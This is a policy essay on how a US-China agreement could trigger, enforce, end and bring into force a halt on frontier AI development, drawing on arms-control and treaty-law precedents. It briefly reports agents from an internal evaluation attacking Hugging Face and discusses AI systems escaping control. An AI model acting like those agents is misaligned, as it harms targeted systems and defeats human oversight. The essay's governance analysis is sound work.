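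Pachocki admits four weaknesses in the measure, which Mint's *Explained* lists:

- Developers use different training data and test sets, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made outside pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, which has greatly increased what models can do.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

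A trigger that missed the later progress would be seriously flawed. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A threshold slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. A developer that reached the limit could also stop advancing its pretraining and put all its effort into later training.

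Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing the company's pretraining curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. He still considers it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Inspectors might use it as an early indicator and rely on other tests to decide whether to activate a halt.

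Comparing scores between companies is easier. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, according to Mowshowitz. The two companies' scores were directly comparable because both divide text into tokens in the same way. For companies that divide it differently, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring performance per byte of text. Companies publishing their progress usually want good scores, but a company close to a limit would want a bad one and could easily get it by submitting a weaker version of its model. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the version themselves.

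OpenAI is also proposing a ceiling for each developer, not a trigger for a general halt. If a standby agreement used the threshold as a trigger, developers well behind the first one to cross it would have to stop too, so they would have a strong reason to dispute that it had been crossed.

### How often an alarm would be wrong

If real danger is rare, even a fairly accurate trigger will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a real danger arises in 5 percent of years, and the trigger detects 90 percent of dangers but misfires in 10 percent of safe years. In 1,000 years, 50 would be dangerous, and the trigger would go off in 45 of them. It would also go off in 95 of the 950 safe years, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 percent, would be correct.

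Drafters could require two triggers to go off before a halt begins. If the two are independent and equally accurate, both detect a danger 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both misfire in 1 percent of safe years (0.1 × 0.1). Then 81 percent of alarms are real, but the share of dangers missed rises from 10 to 19 percent. The table adds a third rule, under which either trigger is enough.

| Rule | Alarms that are right | False alarms in 1,000 years | Missed dangers in 1,000 years |
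|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 32% | 95 | 5 |
| Both of two triggers | 81% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Either of two triggers | 22% | 180.5 | 0.5 |

The same arithmetic applies to governments. If Washington and Beijing each judged the danger independently and with this accuracy, a joint decision would produce the results in the second row, and activation on demand would produce those in the third.

The choice between one trigger and two depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Requiring a second trigger prevents 85.5 false alarms in a thousand years but misses 4.5 more dangers, so it is worthwhile only if a missed danger does less than nineteen times as much harm as a false alarm. A loss of control that killed millions of people would do far more harm than nineteen unnecessary thirty-day halts, which favours the single trigger. However, if two-thirds of alarms were false, governments might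 stop obeying them, and the trigger would then prevent nothing.

Two triggers are also unlikely to be fully independent. If half of the first trigger's misfires also set off the second, both would misfire together in 5 percent of safe years. Assuming they still detected 81 percent of dangers, only 46 percent of alarms would correspond to real dangers. Two tests of the same model by the same laboratory could easily share a fault, so it would be better to pair a test result with an incident reported by an outside victim.

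Governments that agree on how accurate a trigger is may still disagree about whether to believe an alarm. With a single trigger, an official who thinks real danger arises in 1 percent of years should put the chance that the alarm is right at 8 percent. An official who thinks it arises in 20 percent of years should put that chance at 69 percent. An honest government could therefore reject an alarm that its rival takes seriously.

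A sensible compromise would be to let one trigger start a thirty-day halt and require a second to extend it. A false alarm would usually delay development by no more than a month, and investigators could use the time to look for better evidence. However, they might find nothing and let dangerous development resume. Amodei's waiting period works similarly, since it starts with a more capable model and lasts beyond 90 days only if an agency extends it.

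### Ending a halt

A halt that responds to a real danger may have to last much longer than thirty days. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, to see how they end. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave.

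Even written withdrawal rules can cause disputes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, as though the 1993 notice had one day left to run. Finke notes that many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal.

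Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, which means that the condition reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it artificially. The second is sovereignty, or how much control the condition leaves the parties. The third is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, and the fourth is precedent, or whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. The table gives Finke's grades for six conditions.

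| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the text | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
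| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one researcher's judgments, and the high grade for verifying an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke concedes it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. A lack of incidents while limits are in force is also weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe without those limits.

A fixed expiry date is the easiest to verify, and governments tend to agree faster on temporary deals. But the date is not tied to the danger, and developers can spend the halt preparing to restart at full speed the day after it ends. New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. It expired in February 2026 with no replacement, although both countries still had large nuclear arsenals.

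Renewal votes let the parties consider new evidence, but the default matters as much as it did in the snapback. If a halt ends unless both governments renew it, either can end it by refusing. Either can also prolong a halt that continues until both agree to end it, and the one that is behind in AI development may want to for reasons unrelated to safety.

A safety condition fits the purpose of the halt most closely but is the hardest to write. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had ended the halt once a system passed the first test, the parties would have relied on safeguards that soon failed. A council of experts could weigh more evidence,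 but a government that disagreed with its view of the risks might be reluctant to let it decide.

Finke recommends choosing the conditions later. The parties would limit AI development for five years and set up an organisation at the start to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on them in five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke includes this exit mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. Without that risk, Finke would leave it out.

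This gives researchers time to learn what makes a good condition. But because an extension needs agreement, a government that wants to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to end. Finke also assumes a cap on training compute, under which AI would still improve through better data and algorithms. Governments would find a complete five-year halt much harder to accept.

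A standby agreement could set different rules for ending a halt depending on how long it had lasted. The halt could expire automatically after thirty days unless the second trigger had gone off. An extension of several months could require a vote by both governments, and the extra months would give scientists time to propose safety conditions. Only a longer halt would have to meet those conditions before it ended, and by then the parties would know more about the danger.

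Developers would have accumulated chips and ideas during a long halt, so allowing all training to resume on one day could bring a sudden jump in capabilities. Finke envisages raising the compute limit in steps. The parties could test the new models after each step and keep the limit there if the results were worrying, without activating another halt.

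## Bringing an agreed text into force quickly

Governments can activate a halt under an agreement only if it already binds them. If a crisis comes after they have agreed on a text but before they have ratified it, they must either find a quicker way to make it binding or halt development without it. How quickly they can make the text binding depends largely on a few clauses that the drafters may have written years earlier.

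The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which China joined in 1997. The convention was adopted on 22 May 1969 but did not enter into force until 27 January 1980.

### What a signature does

Under Article 12 of the convention, a signature binds a state at once if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states have otherwise agreed to it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can sign without showing written authority. Under international law, Trump and Xi could therefore bind both countries to a halt at a single meeting. The American and Soviet governments used this method for their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which took effect the day they signed it. Whether American law allows a president to do this is a separate question.

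If the treaty requires ratification, a signature creates only the duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty suits a ban on nuclear tests, because one explosion plainly defeats the purpose. It is harder to apply to AI training. A developer that started its largest training run yet the day after the signing would probably defeat the purpose of a halt, but one that finished a run already under way might not. A court would be unlikely to rule in time.

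In May 2002, the United States ended this duty for the Rome Statute, which it had signed but not ratified, by sending a short letter to the UN. For states that have ratified, the duty lasts only while entry into force is not "unduly delayed", so it is doubtful whether they are still bound when a treaty has been stuck for years.

### Who has to ratify

Article 24 lets the negotiators choose when their treaty enters into force. If they don't, it enters into force once all of them have consented.

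The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will take effect only 180 days after ratification by all 44 members of the disarmament conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. This demanding condition prevents any country with the means to build a bomb from staying outside while the others give up testing, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. India announced in 1996 that it would not sign, and objected to a clause that made its consent a condition for everyone else.

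Thirty years later, nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. CTBTO (2026), a report by the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, still describes entry into force as a central priority. The network already operates, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

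The Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to join before it could enter into force, so no single country could block it. Governments adopted the text on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force 328 days later, on 4 November 2016. The United States and China, with about 38 percent of emissions between them, joined on the same day in September 2016, and many others hurried to join before the American presidential election.

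The clause was only one reason the Paris Agreement entered into force quickly. Each country also set its own target and had no legal duty to meet it, whereas a test ban forbids something governments may badly want to do. Quick entry into force also did not keep the United States in the agreement, which it has left twice since 2016.

A halt agreement could take effect once the United States and China consent, with other countries free to join later. A formula based on shares of the world's AI chips would resemble the Paris Agreement's clause, but that clause drew on emissions figures that governments had already reported, and no comparable official figures exist for AI chips.

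### Treating silence as consent

Negotiators can also reverse the usual rule, so that a state is bound unless it objects. This method is called tacit acceptance, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses it to keep safety rules up to date. Under the IMO's 1960 convention on safety at sea, two-thirds of the parties had to expressly accept each amendment before it could take effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect.

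The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, still in force with many amendments, sets a deadline for governments to object to new technical rules. The rules become binding unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that objects in time is not bound, whereas an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds even the parties that voted against it.

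Tacit acceptance is reliable but not especially fast. The objection period is normally at least a year, and another six months pass before the rules apply. After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which took effect in July 2004. Shipowners needed some of that time to train crews and fit equipment.

A halt agreement could shorten the objection period to three days, for instance to extend a halt from training to automated AI research. But the method works only within a treaty already in force, and if the United States and China are the only parties, either could block the change by objecting. A legislature may also dislike being bound because its government failed to reply within three days. The method would be easier to defend for technical changes that engineers have already discussed than for the halt itself.

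### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force if the text provides for this or they agree to it later. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains that provisional application can begin on signature, on a set date or when a state gives notice. The European Union and Britain signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began applying it two days later. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in 2013, although the treaty had no clause allowing this.

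Despite its name, provisional application creates a binding duty unless the states agree otherwise, and a state that breaks the duty is responsible for the breach. But a state can normally end its provisional application just by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission considered adding a default notice period but decided against it, so provisional application can end as soon as the notice arrives. A halt agreement could prevent this by requiring a notice period of, say, thirty days.

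States could also provisionally apply only part of the text. According to the guide, monitoring bodies can begin work during provisional application. The United States and China could sign a standby agreement and immediately begin registering chips and admitting inspectors, while the duty to halt AI development stays dormant.

Provisional application can last for decades. In October 1947, 23 countries agreed on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which they expected to become part of a larger trade organisation. Some of them, including the United States and Britain, began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948. The larger organisation was never created because the US Congress did not approve it, and countries continued to apply the GATT provisionally until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the mid-1990s. A country could leave on sixty days' notice, but most stayed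 because they found membership so useful.

The GATT also let countries keep existing laws that conflicted with many of its rules. Such an exception makes provisional application easier to accept, because a government can join without first changing its laws. In the Energy Charter Treaty, a similar exception led to one of the most expensive legal disputes in history.

### The Yukos case

The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investment in energy and lets investors take a government to arbitration. Russia signed it on 17 December 1994 and applied it provisionally until 18 October 2009, according to Energy Charter's *Russian Federation*, but never ratified it. Under Article 45(1), each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally only to the extent that this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations".

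Between 2003 and 2006, the Russian authorities demanded more than $24 billion in taxes from the oil company Yukos, auctioned its main production business and drove it into bankruptcy. Three foreign-registered companies that had owned most of its shares claimed compensation. In July 2014, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded them about $50 billion. Russia asked the Dutch courts to cancel the awards, arguing that Russian law did not allow this kind of arbitration and that the exception therefore applied.

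The judges disagreed about what those few words in Article 45(1) meant. Bitter, in *The Arbitration Option in Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty*, compares their readings:

| Who decided | What had to conflict with Russian law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration tribunal, 2009 | The principle of applying treaties provisionally | No conflict, so the whole treaty applied |
| District Court of The Hague, 2016 | Any single article, even one that merely lacked a basis in Russian law | The arbitration article did not apply, and the court cancelled the awards |
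| Hague Court of Appeal, 2020 | A category of treaty provisions that Russian law did not allow the government to apply provisionally | No conflict, and the court restored the awards |

According to Bitter, the Dutch Supreme Court accepted the appeal court's result in 2021 without finally choosing between that court's reading and Russia's. It sent back only an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025, when Russia owed more than $65 billion with interest. The High Court of Justice's *Hulley v Russia* (2026) shows that the shareholders were still seeking enforcement in London in early 2026.

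A halt treaty with the same exception would face a similar dispute. If a government had no law that let it order an AI company to stop, the District Court's reading would treat the missing law as a conflict, and the government could apply the treaty provisionally without stopping anyone. Under the Court of Appeal's reading, there would be a conflict only if the government could not obey both the treaty and its own law. A thirty-day halt would end before the first hearing on which reading was right, a question that took more than a decade to argue in the Yukos case.

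Leaving out the exception helps only partly. In general, a state cannot cite its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty it has agreed to apply provisionally. But a company that challenges a stop order in its own country's courts will ask whether domestic law authorises the order, whatever the government has promised abroad. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Setting the Stage for the Final Yukos Setting Aside Verdict* (2021) reports that an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court noted that critics see provisional application as a potential threat to the separation of powers. Before each government signs, the drafters should ask it to list its conflicting laws and explain how it would stop its companies.

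### A Security Council resolution

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member without their ratification. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. The resolution required governments to freeze terrorists' assets, make it a crime to finance terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven and report to a new committee within 90 days.

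Resolution 1373 drew on a convention against the financing of terrorism that governments had adopted in 1999. The convention needed 22 parties to enter into force and had only four at the time of the September 11 attacks. The resolution made some of the convention's main duties binding on all states before the convention entered into force. The Security Council could do the same with an agreed halt text by attaching it to a resolution.

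Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, and critics complained that some governments used it against peaceful opponents. A resolution that ordered states to stop "dangerous AI development" without defining it would leave similar room for abuse. A resolution with an agreed text attached could use definitions that the experts had already settled.

The UN Security Council cannot impose a halt on the United States or China, because each can veto any resolution. Even if both wanted a halt, Russia could demand something in return for its vote. A resolution is more useful for extending a halt that the two countries have already begun, since it could oblige every other government to stop projects on its territory. It should have an end date, because otherwise any permanent member could veto the later resolution needed to lift the halt.

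### Stopping without a treaty

Leaders who cannot wait for any of these procedures can announce that they will stop if the other side does, as the nuclear powers did in 1958. The Soviet Union announced in March that it would stop testing. On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer.

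The ten weeks' notice led to a rush of tests. The United States carried out 37 in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn, tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise but that it would still refrain from testing, so the moratorium survived a breach in its first week.

The moratorium then weakened without collapsing. In December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. In July 1961, as the crisis over Berlin worsened, he told his weapons scientists to prepare a new series of tests, more than seven weeks before he announced it publicly. The series included the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.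 The laboratories had remained ready to resume testing despite the moratorium.

A second set of parallel promises lasted longer. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to match these steps, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar ones eight days later. By mid-1992, the United States had brought the weapons home from its ships and most of its foreign bases, and Russia had collected the Soviet weapons from the other former republics.

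Both leaders had reasons to act even if the other did not. The Cold War in Europe was over, so the American weapons had lost most of their purpose, and after the failed coup of August 1991 both governments worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. Neither side could inspect the other, and the promises had no end date but gradually weakened. American officials later concluded that Russia had not kept all of them, and in 2023 Russia said it had begun moving short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus.

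The 1991 promises were also harder to reverse. Rebuilding a dismantled warhead takes time, whereas a developer can resume a paused training run within hours. An AI halt by parallel announcement would be closer to the 1958 moratorium, unless the two countries also disabled or sealed some of their chips. The Article XIV Conference (2025), where states promote the test-ban treaty, urged governments in a draft declaration to maintain today's test moratoria, but noted that these lack the permanent, binding effect of a treaty in force. Today's moratoria have still lasted far longer than the 1958 one. From 1999 to the 2025 meeting, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon.

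### One halt by seven routes

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents accept a finished halt text on 1 March. The table shows estimates of when the halt could begin by each route. These estimates apply only if domestic law allows both presidents to consent and to order their companies to stop. They allow two days to arrange a signing. The other timings are based on the precedents above, except for the three-day objection period.

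| Route | Earliest start | How the halt could end |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel announcements | 1 March, or 9 March at the pace of 1991 | Either leader changes course, without breaking any agreement |
| Activation of a treaty already ratified | 1 or 2 March | By the rules in the text |
| Agreement binding on signature | 3 March | By the rules in the text |
| Signature with provisional application | 3 March | By notice, at once unless the text sets a period |
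| Change by tacit acceptance to a treaty already in force | 4 March with a three-day objection period; September of the next year at the IMO's usual pace | By the treaty's own rules |
| Security Council resolution | 14 March, if it takes as long as the one endorsing the 2013 framework on Syria's chemical weapons | On its end date, or by a new resolution that nobody vetoes |
| Signature followed by ratification | 17 May at the pace of the 1963 test ban; late December at that of New START | By formal withdrawal, usually after months of notice |

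Ratifying a thirty-day halt would be pointless because the halt would end before ratification was complete. The two leaders could announce the halt on 1 March, sign the text two days later and apply it provisionally, with thirty days' notice required to withdraw. Signing would mainly add the notice period, which would rule out the kind of sudden exit that ended the first nuclear test moratorium.

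A halt lasting years would need ratification, because it would have to survive changes of leadership and a new president could more easily abandon a promise that a predecessor made alone. The governments could begin ratification during the provisional halt, so that the lasting commitment was ready if they needed it. But if one government failed to ratify, the other might conclude that the halt was about to end and prepare to resume training, much as Soviet laboratories prepared to resume nuclear testing in 1961.

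## Starting with two states or with many

Every government that must approve a halt can delay it, and every government left out can host the work that the others have stopped. The drafters of a standby agreement therefore have to decide which states write the text, which must approve it before it takes effect, and which may join later. They have three main options:

- The United States and China agree on a text between themselves and later open it to other countries.
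- A small group negotiates from the start. It would include the states with the leading laboratories and those that supply essential chips or chipmaking equipment, so probably the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, with some arrangement for Taiwan.
- The United Nations calls a conference open to all its members, as it did for the climate convention.

### The case for two

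MIRI framed its draft as an agreement between the United States and China because the two countries lead the world in AI by a wide margin. Scher and colleagues add that a small number of parties can approve changes to an agreement faster, which matters for compute limits that go out of date within months.

They also estimate how soon other developers would catch up. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, but they suggest that the number of parties a halt needs depends on how long it lasts. Two are enough for ninety days, while a ten-year halt would need nearly every country that could build or buy a large data centre.

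A two-party agreement should also protect secrets better, because fewer inspectors would see a company's code and data. But this advantage is limited, because American companies worry most about Chinese inspectors, and a US-China agreement would let them in first.

MIRI's plan would use incentives and penalties to attract other countries. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. The founders would pay for much of the early monitoring, which would be most expensive while many countries were still outside. Countries that stayed out would be unable to buy advanced chips or sell AI services to members, and might face sanctions. These penalties would matter to most countries with many advanced chips, because they depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

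Starting with two states might also let governments act before companies find ways around the rules. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* reports that American firms mostly responded to a decade of tariffs and export controls on China by rerouting their business. It argues that AI companies have not yet moved beyond governments' reach in this way.

### Why two may not be enough

The United States and China do not control the chip supply chain by themselves. It also depends on the Dutch machines that print the chips and on TSMC of Taiwan, which makes almost all the processors. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, along with the American firm Micron, dominate the market for the fast memory those processors need. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing. MIRI thinks that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies,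 no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders' existing stocks would also lose value as chips wear out and become obsolete.

This is the strongest argument for a small group, but China would be badly outnumbered in it, because the other chipmaking members are all American allies or partners. Taiwan's membership would also be difficult, since Beijing regards the island as part of China and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. The IAEA has handled a similar problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

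Training can also move abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by IFP that, before new American restrictions in November, China was on course to obtain nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres overseas by the end of 2027. A two-party agreement could require companies to stop wherever they train. MIRI's draft would also forbid members' citizens to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. But Chinese and American inspectors could not enter a data centre in Malaysia without Malaysia's permission.

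MIRI warns that even a few researchers who relocate could greatly help a project outside the agreement, because so few people know how to advance frontier AI. Companies in participating countries would also lobby against rules that their foreign competitors did not have to follow.

The case for a universal negotiation rests mainly on legitimacy. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign users of two new models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everyone. Governments that can lose access to an important technology overnight have good reason to want a say in its rules. They may also be more willing to enforce a halt they helped write. However, if a UN conference works by consensus, a country with no AI industry can hold up the text to win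 concessions on something else.

Some proposals combine the options. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that recommends a deal among all the major powers that would include a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but the work would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

### If the middle powers went first

A middle power is a country with considerable economic or diplomatic weight but no realistic prospect of leading in AI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), none can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own, but together they can preserve some freedom of choice.

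In September, 20 countries and the EU called for controls on frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland led the group, which included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but not Britain. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that the Netherlands signed but the United States and China did not.

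*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a much more forceful plan. Middle powers would make a binding agreement without waiting for either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, they could show that they were willing to act, without antagonising the superpowers or taking on much of the burden.

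After activation, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in AI research, every member would impose the same penalty at the same time, so that no single member bore all the retaliation. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence. A superpower could avoid these measures by joining the agreement and accepting verification. Once one superpower had joined, the other would be more isolated.

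The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have about 9 percent of its people. The EU and India alone would roughly meet both conditions, so India's decision might determine whether the plan took effect.

The United States could respond by offering members separate deals, or threatening them individually, until enough of them left. It can also restrict some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, which weakens the threat to withhold Dutch machines. According to the proposal itself, economic isolation may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach. The plan could put early pressure on Washington and Beijing to negotiate, but it would be a poor way to stop a training run during a crisis.

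Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a milder proposal in a commentary summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want middle powers to open their markets only to AI companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits, and they suggest agreeing on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Companies could not easily ignore their combined market, but these rules would not halt frontier development.

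### If the United States acted alone

The essay *America First* suggests that slowing AI may not require a treaty. Chinese developers appear to make some of their progress by distillation, or training their models on the output of American ones. If they depend on it heavily, slower public releases in the United States would slow China too. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

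The essay also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. Without American models to copy, the Chinese laboratories would probably progress more slowly, but they would not stop. MIRI expects that if the leading country halts, the country in second place will catch up and then continue past it.

The arrangement described in the essay would also leave a risk of losing control of AI systems inside the companies. American companies would withhold new capabilities from the public but continue much of their internal work, which would preserve their lead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from an internal evaluation, so slower releases would not have prevented the attack.

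A short halt by the United States alone is more plausible. Thirty days would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead, and a president might accept that loss after an accident at an American laboratory. China might then match the halt, as the nuclear powers matched each other's testing halts in 1958.

### How many approvals to require

Suppose each government has an 80 percent chance of completing its approval within ninety days, whatever the others do. If *n* named governments must all approve, the chance that they all do so in time is 0.8ⁿ. The middle column of the table gives the results, including the one for the 44 states that the test ban treaty names.

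| Approvals required | Chance within 90 days if independent | Chance if a shared alarm affects everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 64% | 71% |
| Five named states | 33% | 58% |
| 44 named states | 0.005% | 8% |
| The United States, China and any 28 of 42 others | 63% | 68% |

For 44 named states to do as well as two, each would need a 99 percent chance of finishing on time.

But governments do not decide independently. A frightening incident would alarm many of them at once, and some would follow the United States or China, as many did in joining the Paris Agreement. In the last column, governments are assumed to be alarmed in three out of four crises, and each then has a 95 percent chance of approving in time. In the remaining crises, each has a 35 percent chance. Each government's average chance is still 80 percent, but the chance that all 44 named states approve in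 time rises to about 8 percent. That is more than a thousand times higher than before, but still very low.

Governments can also make each other's approval less likely. The last state whose approval is needed can demand the most in return for it, so the United States and China might each wait for the other to approve first. The two-party figures would then be too optimistic.

If states can join later, an agreement can have many members without needing many approvals to take effect. If it takes effect when the United States and China approve, the chance of that remains 64 percent however many other states they invite. If the other 42 have the same odds as before, about 34 of them would have joined after ninety days. The table's last row shows that even a large minimum membership lowers the chance only slightly if most of the states are interchangeable. Drafters should therefore require approval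 by name only from the states without which the halt would fail.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had an entry condition of this kind. It could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any forty other states had ratified it. That happened in March 1970, twenty months after the treaty opened for signature.

The idea of banning the spread of nuclear weapons came from a smaller country, Ireland, which began campaigning for it at the UN in 1958. Negotiators later worked on the text in a disarmament committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. The two countries presented separate drafts in 1965. They disagreed mainly over an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several allies, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany partial control of the weapons.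 The United States let the plan lapse, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank.

Over the next ten months, other governments won significant changes. The August draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, but the final text obliges every party to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. Mexico helped obtain this article and a stronger promise of help with peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty's duration changed from unlimited to 25 years, after which the parties would decide on an extension. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

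The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set unequal terms. Only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep nuclear weapons. The rest gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian technology and the promise of disarmament talks. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which removed one source of pressure on the nuclear powers. India has never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory. In 2017, frustration over disarmament led 122 countries to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has signed it.

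The timing is encouraging for an AI halt. The two superpowers needed about two years to agree with each other, but the wider negotiation took only ten months. Some important countries took far longer to join. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, and France and China joined only in 1992.

Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty eventually reached about 190 states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and all four have nuclear weapons. MIRI wants its proposed agreement to have at least as much participation as the treaty. But it also argues that one reckless project anywhere could cause human extinction. If so, matching the treaty's participation would not be enough.

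A halt would be fairer than the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the two leading countries would restrict themselves first, but they would still keep their lead in existing models. Access to supervised computing clusters could give other countries a reason to join, as access to civilian nuclear technology did in 1968. Those countries would probably also want firm conditions for ending the halt, because the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith achieved little.

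### What Washington and Beijing now want

Trump rejected global regulation of AI in his Shenzhen speech, but he also said that the technology's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations. He may have meant national rules, or a deal with China that involves no international regulator. In either case, an agreement between the two states would have better prospects in Washington than anything from the UN.

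His administration's vocabulary would also complicate the drafting. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that a September executive order defines "super intelligence" as artificial intelligence. The term therefore no longer marks a threshold at which more capable systems would need closer checks. Under that definition, a treaty banning super intelligence would ban all AI, so MIRI's draft would need another term for what it forbids.

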